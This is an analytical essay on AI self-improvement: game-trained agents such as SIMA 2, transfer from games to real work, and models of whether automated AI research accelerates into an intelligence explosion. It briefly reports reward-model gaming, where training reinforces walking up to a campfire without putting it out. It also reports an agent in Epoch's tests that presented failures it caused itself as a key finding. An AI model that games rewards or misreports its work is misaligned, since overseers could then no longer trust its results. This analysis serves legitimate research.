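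The essay's best recent example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more by working with a formal proof checker. A proof checker is as strict as the rules of Go, so this result, though impressive, doesn't show that trial and error will work when the reward is a noisy stand-in for what people want. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that combines many signals according to the user's goal and corrects itself using the user's feedback, but they present no experiment that tests the idea.

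Both have since founded companies to pursue this kind of learning. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Sutton's is working on an AI that learns in real time, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

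### SIMA 2 and its self-improvement loop

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind described in December 2025, is an attempt to get the missing tasks and rewards from language models. The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It sees the screen and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, the agent got most of its training data by volume from people playing games, with text instructions attached. It then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success software could check. Without this preparation, the same Flash-Lite model completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Google DeepMind then tested the agent on games it had not trained on.

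The two games were ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the player gathers materials and builds a village, and Minecraft, where SIMA 2 had at least some success in 26 of 50 kinds of task. Google DeepMind also recruited people who had played other video games but neither of these. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 32% of the time on a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% on a sample of Minecraft tasks. Their performance as beginners was hard to measure because they learned how the game worked within two or three tasks. No result for SIMA 2 comes close to this sample efficiency.

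The self-improvement loop begins when a Gemini model, the *task setter*, looks at the current state of the game and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there, such as to gather some berries. After the agent tries, another Gemini model, the *reward model*, watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The scoring instructions cover whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted actions. The researchers tuned these instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

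To see whether practice alone helped, the researchers first left out the task setter and used a fixed list of ASKA tasks. At first the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After repeated rounds, its score passed 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for several hours. It learned to find a rain collector, an object it had not encountered before, and to put out a campfire.

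In the full version, the task setter chose the tasks and concentrated on whatever the agent was doing badly. The agent struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in the training games, but learned to use it. A person then gave the trained agent instructions for progressing through a new game. Within an hour it had built a shelter, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 did.

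The researchers also ran the loop in worlds generated by another AI model, Genie 3, which produces a photorealistic scene from a description or an image and continues it frame by frame in response to the player's actions. The agent practised in urban scenes, mostly finding its way to objects such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, such as finding a red mushroom, although the agent had not practised there.

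That last result matters most for the argument, since an agent that only got better at the sweet shop would have learned very little. A world generator could also provide far more variety than any catalogue of finished games. But the tasks were simple, and it is unclear how much an agent can learn about reality from scenes a model has made up. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Generated worlds are a borderline case of synthetic data because the agent's experience is its own, but a model produces the world it acts in. If Genie 3 gets how a door behaves wrong, the agent will practise opening a door that behaves unlike a real one.

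Google DeepMind doesn't report how many attempts SIMA 2 made or how many hours the loop ran. The results show roughly how much the agent learned, but not how fast it learned by any of the three measures.

### Where the loop breaks

The reward model's mistakes do the most damage when a skill is new, so a model that is accurate enough to refine a skill may be too unreliable to teach it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent truly succeeds in 10 attempts out of 100 and the reward model wrongly passes one failure in ten. The training data then contain 19 apparent successes, nine of which are failures. Once the agent succeeds 80 times out of 100, the same error rate means that only two of the 82 apparent successes are failures.

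Some mistakes will also be systematic. If the reward model tends to give high marks when the agent walks up to a campfire and stops, training will reinforce that behavior whether or not the fire goes out. The score will rise just as it would if the agent had learned the task.

The ASKA scores are hard to interpret because the model that trained the agent also graded it. Google DeepMind has automatic checks for ASKA that don't depend on the reward model, and used them to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, but the self-improvement curves use the reward model's scores. The scoring also weakens the comparison with people because it penalises unnecessary actions. A person who collected as many berries as the agent could score lower for wandering on the way. The shelter is better evidence because it exists in the game regardless of how the reward model scored it.

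Learning also stalls if the tasks stop getting harder. An agent gains almost nothing from repeating what it always gets right, and it has no successes to learn from on a task it always fails, so the task setter has to keep finding tasks in between. In ASKA it could do so for a while, but a shelter comes early in the game, and nobody has shown the loop continuing through the long chains of dependent goals that the Minecraft team needed. *GameBoyWorlds*, a test designed for this sort of learning, appeared only in September 2026. It lets agents play a training game freely, with no demonstrations, instructions or game-specific rewards, then tests what they have learned using 50 tasks for each of ten games.

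The loop also never changes the Gemini models that set the tasks and assign the rewards. The tasks are limited to what Gemini can propose, and the rewards to what it can recognise in a video. An agent that became much better than Gemini at understanding a game would be limited by Gemini's judgment, just as Silver and Sutton say agents are limited by the judgment of human raters. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem, because the rules of Go are as reliable for a superhuman player as for a beginner. Google can replace Gemini with a stronger version, but that improvement would come from Google's work on Gemini, not from SIMA 2's play in ASKA. SIMA 2 also has a short memory, as Lumine 2 does, and practice doesn't lengthen it.

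### Getting better at tasks and getting better at learning

An agent can improve at tasks without improving its method of learning. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero played Go far better than it had on the first day, but it was still learning by the procedure its designers had written. It hadn't found a way to learn from fewer games, and if they had applied the same procedure to chess, the 29 million games of Go would not have helped it learn chess any faster. The same is true of SIMA 2, whose developers chose the loop, the scoring instructions and the training algorithm.

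The tests in natural landscapes come closer, but they show that the agent starts a new task at a higher level, not that it learns faster from there. A pianist who takes up the organ starts ahead of a novice but doesn't necessarily improve more per lesson. The paper reports no experiment that could show whether SIMA 2 had become a better learner. Google DeepMind would have to run the loop in one game after another and count the attempts each new game required. If the tenth game took far less practice than the first, that would be evidence for the feedback in the argument's third premise.

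AI can also work directly on the learning method. Silver has said in an interview that DeepMind used reinforcement learning to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and that these outperformed the ones people had designed. This is closer to AI research than to practising a game, because it produces a better way to train the next agent. SIMA 2's hours in ASKA only made it better at the tasks it had practised and others like them.

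## Whether skill learned in games carries over to other work

*Transfer* means getting better at one task by training on another. SIMA 2's skills transferred to places where it had not practised, but those were also simulated. The argument about self-improvement depends on a harder kind of transfer, from cheap simulated worlds to paid work.

### The speed limit

Cotra and Narayanan's 2025 discussion started from Narayanan's thesis that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A company that wants a dependable agent for booking travel has to let it fail under real conditions and learn from the failures. That takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan thinks systems can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers always having to write special rules, but he expects much of that learning to happen inside organisations doing real work,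 where mistakes are expensive. He finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because a report, unlike a purchase, doesn't commit the user to anything.

Cotra replies that most of the learning could take place in simulated tasks and in the AI companies' own offices. If this practice taught a system how to learn, the system might need little experience of any particular job.

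Cotra also questions Narayanan's account of why agents are unreliable. He treats reliability as separate from capability, so an agent might be able to book a flight but get it wrong too often to be useful. Cotra suspects that the gap comes from one or two missing abilities, perhaps noticing and correcting one's own errors and learning without huge amounts of data. A system that acquired both could become reliable at many jobs at about the same time, without its developers having to work on each one separately. Narayanan granted that a long delay isn't logically necessary, but he thinks it is the most likely outcome.

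### What Cotra's figures imply

Cotra guessed, as an illustration, that practice in video games might cut the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. She had in mind examples of long pieces of work. If each example is a week spent on a client's case, and a company can place 1,000 copies of its agent in law firms at once, collecting the examples would take ten weeks with the practice in games and about 190 years without it.

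| Saving due to games | Real examples needed | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 | 192 years |
| Tenfold | 1,000,000 | 19 years |
| Hundredfold | 100,000 | 23 months |
| Thousandfold (Cotra's guess) | 10,000 | 10 weeks |

The figures of one week per example and a thousand copies are as hypothetical as Cotra's own. Still, by this arithmetic, her worry requires very strong transfer. A tenfold saving would be an impressive research result, but training would still take 19 years. The number of copies matters just as much. With 100,000 copies, the agent could collect all ten million examples in under two years without playing any games.

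Law firms would have to agree to that, so the cost of errors also matters. If supervising the agent and repairing its mistakes costs $500 a week, ten million week-long examples cost $5 billion and ten thousand cost $5 million. A very rich company might pay $5 billion to automate one profession. If each profession took only ten thousand examples, the same money would cover a thousand professions.

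Ten thousand examples may also be too few to include the unusual cases that Narayanan emphasises. A complication that arises once in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample that small, whereas an agent with ten million examples would see it about a thousand times. The games would therefore have to teach the agent to cope with complications it had never seen, as well as raise its average skill.

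### What would change their minds

Strong transfer from games, or an ability developed almost entirely in a laboratory, would shift Narayanan's view. He agreed that either of two more everyday results proposed by Cotra would too. The first was an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, since he doesn't expect high costs to last. The second was a general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send email and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He counted about half a dozen barriers to such a product, and if they were all overcome within a year or two, he would want to understand how.

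He also suggested testing whether a model could learn an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook. Cotra knew of one attempt but found it unsatisfying because the model didn't come close to fluency. She had looked for a good measure of learning from few examples and found none, since it is hard to confirm that the material is new to the model.

Cotra did not say what would persuade her of the speed limit, but her account implies an answer. If companies trained systems heavily on games and code, and each new job still took about as many real examples to learn as before, rapid progress could not happen in the way she describes.

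By late 2026, there was something like the personal assistant that Cotra described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can fill in online forms, organise a calendar and update a company's customer records. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes a task, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Narayanan would overlook the slowness, but a failure rate above one in four is the kind of unreliability he meant. But tasks that take a model 40 minutes are probably harder than booking a flight.

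Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are also getting better fast at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. Results for a full day of office work are more mixed. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) gives results for 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays with changing responsibilities and company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

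These results count against a strict version of the speed limit, but they are poor evidence of transfer from games. As Cotra pointed out, outsiders can't test for transfer because they don't know what developers trained a model on. A model that books flights well may have practised on thousands of imitation airline websites. Narayanan had said that truly convincing simulations would also count against his view, so the results would weaken it somewhat whether the skill came from games or from simulations. If it came from simulations, Cotra's thousandfold saving would remain untested, because the model would have practised the job itself.

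### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has tried to test models in conditions closer to real employment by giving them its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. The models had roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

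Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October 2026 round. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees' work, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece they produced. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try, and it now partly automates that task in its daily work.

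The models were better at coding and data analysis than at anything that took judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. When an agent misreads a situation in a game, its next move often fails and reveals the mistake, but a similar mistake in research may go unnoticed until a colleague reads the results.

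In November, Hong (2026) published a second round of tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. GPT-6 Astra failed to notice its own errors in its pilot experiment, and this is one of the two abilities that Cotra thought were missing. By her account, models without it should still be unreliable. Narayanan's account predicts the same thing, so the test can't show which account is right.

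Success in games did not guarantee that a model would meet Epoch's employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, did not meet it, and neither did its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game, at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs, against an estimated 85% for top human players.

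Scores on freelance work are also low but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent at the benchmark's release did so on 2.5%, though the newer models also had better software around them.

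Narayanan can fairly cite this as evidence that general ability does not yet replace experience inside an organisation. But a single attempt without feedback is a severe test. Many new employees would have their first piece of work sent back, and would do better the next week because someone had told them what was wrong. Cotra's argument depends on how many such corrections a model would need, which Epoch did not measure.

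### Experiments that isolate the effect of games

Researchers can find out what games contribute by training a small model on games alone and testing it on something else. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with three text games: tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a negotiation game. The model played both sides, and its only reward was the game's result. Training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples each.

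They then tested the model on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although its training on games included no such questions. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7. Liu and colleagues found habits in the model's written reasoning that are useful for both the games and the test questions, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

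A gain of ten points from such simple games is surprising, and it may have little to do with games. Training on poker alone produced almost 90% of the improvement, raising the score to 43.4. Qwen3-4B-Base is a *base model*, meaning it has learned to continue text but has had little training in answering questions. Practice at reasoning towards almost any checkable result might bring out abilities it already had. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to answer questions, gained only 2.0 points. But bringing out existing abilities in base models can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also report a benefit for a model already trained to reason.

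Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Stratagem*, with mixed results. The model they trained with the official SPIRAL code scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition mathematics problems, while the untrained model scored 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same problems. The five-point drop amounts to two questions and could easily be chance. The gap between 45% and 61.6% is harder to attribute to chance, though differences in the training setup may account for some of it.

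Feng and colleagues think that a reward for winning teaches the wrong lessons along with the right ones. "King beats Queen" helps a poker player and nobody else, while listing the cases and computing an expected value helps with many problems. They therefore changed the signal that tells the training algorithm how strongly to reinforce each game:

new signal = game signal × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and assigned both scores. φ ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning is abstract, while ψ ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens from turn to turn. With this change, the model's score on AMC-23 rose to 60%, and its score on a programming test rose by about ten points. On the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics contest, it solved six of the 30 problems, up from three. But the model was no longer learning from games alone, because GPT-4's scores also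 guided which kinds of reasoning it kept.

Li, Zhang and colleagues make the most useful comparison in *GameSmith* (2026). They had language models invent 26 new games and check each one by programming it twice, independently. A larger model played these games against itself, and they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to imitate its play. They also trained copies of the smaller model on the same amount of the larger model's work on ordinary reasoning problems, and on the three SPIRAL games.

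| Training | Average score on 13 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation, three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Imitation, reasoning problems without games | 60.8 |
| Imitation, invented games and their variants | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Training the model to imitate play of the invented games added 17 points, while training it on the reasoning problems added 15.3, so the games' advantage was 1.7 points. Self-play, in which the model learned from its own experience, added another 2.4. These effects are small, but they show that games can be about as good a source of practice as conventional reasoning problems, and software can produce games without limit. Transfer also grew with the number of different families of games, as Cotra's route would require.

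All three experiments trained small models on turn-based text games and tested them on questions with definite answers. Liu and colleagues also mention ViGaL, in which training on visual games improved a model's mathematics. Training on open-world games may transfer less well or even do harm. For example, gameplay training lowered SIMA 2's scores in mathematics and science.

A higher test score also doesn't measure the quantity Cotra guessed. To measure it, researchers would have to let only one of two copies of a model practise on games, then train both to do the same real job and count the examples each needed. None of the three teams did this.

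### Closed games and an open world

Some critics doubt that any amount of practice in games would be enough. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* that games lack an essential feature of the world, change without warning. Players of ordinary games face uncertainty that more play would remove, and uncertainty from dice or shuffled cards, whose odds they can calculate. Economists call uncertainty *Knightian* when there is no basis for calculating odds. A chess program would face Knightian uncertainty if the rook suddenly began to move like a bishop, making everything the program had learned about the value of its position useless.

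They illustrate the weakness with a small neural network that learned a simple pattern from data with a gap in it. Its average squared error was about 0.01 outside the gap and 0.29 inside, where a person could easily have filled in the pattern. To test for the missing ability, they propose games whose rules, rewards and available actions can change abruptly at any point. They also propose training an agent on chess and then its variants, before asking it to play poker or backgammon after five or ten demonstrations.

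Much of this objection applies to the games researchers have traditionally chosen, and they can choose others. ARC-AGI-3 conceals its rules from the player, and GPT-6 Astra still scored 99.9%. The *GameSmith* collection includes 86 variants with altered rules, such as tic-tac-toe in which the first move can't be in the centre. An agent that practises on enough altered games might learn to expect changes and adapt to them, which would be more useful than knowing any particular set of rules. However, a programmer or a language model wrote each variant from a template, and real surprises are often ones that nobody would have thought to write. The argument would be more convincing if an agent trained this way coped with rules that changed halfway through an unfamiliar kind of game.

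George Hotz, a programmer who blogs as geohot (2023), makes a different objection, that the world contains other computers, some of which may be modelling a new system while it models them. A Go board is far too small to contain a computer that plays Go, so the rules a program has to learn stay simple however clever its opponent is. Hotz gives the stock market as an example of the harder problem. Anyone can train a large model on past prices, but every hedge fund is already doing so, and prices depend on what they all do. He concludes that no system will master the world through self-play unless it has an enormous advantage over the rest, such as control of most of the world's computing power.

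Narayanan similarly said that a company needs an edge over its competitors to succeed, and if an AI is good at running one, the competitors can use copies of it too. Cotra agreed that the standard would rise as everyone adopted AI, but replied that people would then be unable to compete without it and might have to let it make all the decisions. Hotz's point is a good reason to doubt that one system could suddenly outperform everyone at trading. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an agent could learn a job, because much work, such as finding a fault in a program, isn't a contest against an opponent who adapts.

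That also narrows where the speed limit applies. Cotra's main concern was that companies would apply AI to AI research first, and an agent doing that work has to learn inside the AI company itself. A failed experiment there usually wastes some computing time and harms no customer. Epoch's results suggest that models are still poor at designing and interpreting experiments, but an AI company can let them practise in its own laboratory for as long as it likes, without needing permission from an outside organisation such as a law firm or hospital.

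## When self-improvement speeds itself up

A feedback loop starts when an agent's work improves the process that produces agents, for instance by finding a cheaper way to run the same training. The next agent is then better or cheaper, and can do more of this work. An AI company can let its models practise research in its own laboratory, but practice alone doesn't create this loop. When SIMA 2 learned to use a crafting menu, for example, the method for training the next agent stayed the same.

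AI companies have moved in steps towards having AI do their research. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, people at first wrote all the code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. From 2023 staff copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 AI agents wrote and edited code themselves, sometimes entire files. If AI also chose the experiments and interpreted the results, it would be doing all the research.

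Thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that fully automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of one system. GovAI uses *intelligence explosion* to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that automating AI research could trigger one, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

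A larger research workforce makes progress faster, but progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. If automation multiplied research effort by ten overnight, progress would jump to a higher speed, and might then speed up further, hold steady or slow down. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) points out that the jump alone could be large enough to count as an intelligence explosion.

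### The condition for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

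In the other version, the second doubling takes three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the total never exceeds eight months, no matter how many doublings occur. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress slows if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by more than a factor of two each time, and accelerates if it grows by less.

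The same condition can be written in symbols. Let A be the level of the software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose that

A = kR^r

where k is a constant and r is the number of times A doubles whenever R doubles. Once AI does all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to A:

rate of change of R = cA

where c is another constant. The percentage growth rate of A is r times that of R, which makes it rcA/R. Since R is proportional to A^(1/r), the growth rate of A is proportional to

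A^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies A's growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r) and the time until the next doubling by 2^(1/r − 1). Growth accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 in the version where growth slows and 1.7 in the version where it accelerates.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
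|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 4½ years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. A lot could still happen within a year even if progress fizzles. At r = 0.7, the first five doublings take only about ten months and make the software 32 times better. Eth and Davidson think this might be comparable to a year of today's progress, including gains from new hardware.

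In these equations, a rise in A lets a company run more AI researchers but doesn't make each one more able. If A rises a thousandfold, the company can run a thousand copies where it used to run one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

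Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for several fields, measuring effort by the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 |
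| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, though its estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjust upwards, because better training combined with better prompting and faster running could as much as double r, and new abilities that efficiency figures miss could double it again. That brings their best guess for r to between 1 and 4.

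But computing power grew throughout the period these estimates cover, and some of the improvement in software may be due to the extra hardware. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson cut their range to between 0.5 and 2. The adjustments in both directions are judgments, and they are large enough to determine the answer.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about two and a half months with r at 3.6 and about 1,500 years with r at 0.4. Davidson and colleagues therefore give a software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. Ho and Whitfill, who work with Epoch AI, say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

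r would not stay constant either. It must fall to zero when software reaches the limit of what a given set of chips can do, because no amount of research could then improve the software. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this limit is about 13 powers of ten away, which they equate with four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If they are right, an acceleration could go far before reaching the limit.

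### A loop that still includes people

The condition r > 1 applies when AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that also applies while people do part of it. The condition is for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up while human labour and computing power stay fixed.

Their condition is a product of *elasticities*. An elasticity measures how strongly an output responds to an input: if raising the input by 1% raises the output by 2%, the elasticity is 2. The loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, from more capable AI to more effective research, and from there back to better algorithms. It sustains an acceleration if

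r × E₁ × E₂ > 1

Here r is the return to research, as before. E₁ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capabilities, and E₂ is the elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency. When AI does all the research, software that is 1% better yields 1% more research, so E₁ × E₂ equals 1 and the condition is again r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. To sustain an acceleration, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

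Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly. The best available estimate starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Studies at the time could not show that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff report that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so 9% is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

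They also think the true value is rising, which an average over 16 points would hide. Suppose the first eight points made research only 1.2 times as productive. The last eight would then have to multiply productivity by a further 3.3, or about 15% per point, which is at the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and everything else stays the same, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, so 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

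### Why Naam finds a weaker loop

The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he writes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Yet 9% is more than half of 15%, which suggests that the loop needs to be less than twice as strong. The model in his chart comes from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all the co-authors belong, so the two estimates probably differ because of the model's inputs.

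The most likely reason is the size of the speed-up. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those numbers instead of Anthropic's fourfold gain, the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

Research also takes more than labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a fourfold gain applies only to that third, the loop is about five times too weak. With a twofold gain, it is about eleven times too weak. Either correction would explain most of Naam's range.

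Both figures describe the loop while people still did much of the work. It could strengthen quickly as they do less. If AI did half of all research tasks instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so a modest speed-up today is weak evidence about what full automation would do. It does show that full automation is some way off. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports Naam's argument that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short chunks of the research process.

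Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

### Ideas get harder to find

Economists have found diminishing returns to research in industries from farming to semiconductors. These industries have needed more and more research to keep output growing at a steady rate. Smith describes an analysis by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that suggests the same is true of AI. Progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

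Progress can still accelerate when each doubling takes more effort than the last. In the toy model's accelerating version, every doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. Garicano and Imas's finding is a serious objection only if the effort required grows faster than the workforce that AI supplies, and r is meant to measure whether it does.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Both fields, he says, reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas, and both let an AI practise on problems whose answers it can check. His comparison is strongest for work such as making a program run faster, which an automatic test can score in minutes, and weaker for deciding which experiment deserves a month of computing time. When Epoch AI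 tested models on its own staff's work, they were much better at coding than at that kind of judgment.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as companies put more agents and computing power into a problem, more of the work will be duplicated or wasted. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that progress towards understanding intelligence makes further progress harder.

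A standard growth model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out, keeps these two problems apart:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model, r equals λ/β, so a fully automated loop accelerates when λ is larger than β.

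Wasted effort among agents working in parallel makes acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose λ is 0.5, so a million agents make progress only a thousand times as fast as one. Progress would still accelerate if β were 0.4, since r would be 1.25, but it would slow if β were 0.6, since r would be 0.83.

### Experiments need computing power

An automated researcher can have a thousand ideas in a day and still have to wait for an available chip to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and training runs for finished models used 10%. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, computing power is a *bottleneck*, an input whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are.

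The effect can be severe well before thinking becomes useless. If labour's share of research costs stays at a third, multiplying labour by a thousand multiplies research effort by only ten.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software makes experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could catch bugs before a run begins and stop the run as soon as the result is clear. They could also shift to work that needs little computing power, such as improving prompts and harnesses.

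These replies depend on lessons from small models applying to large ones, and some evidence suggests that many don't. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that training algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If some improvements appear only at large scale, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would miss them.

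Resolving the dispute requires data that only the AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the people, twice the chips, or both. An earlier attempt used public data to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

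Training takes time as well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines *generation time* as the time it takes to go once around the loop, and shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be very fast if the generation time stays constant. If capability squared every three months, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, it would eventually outgrow any exponential, but it would still be finite at every date.

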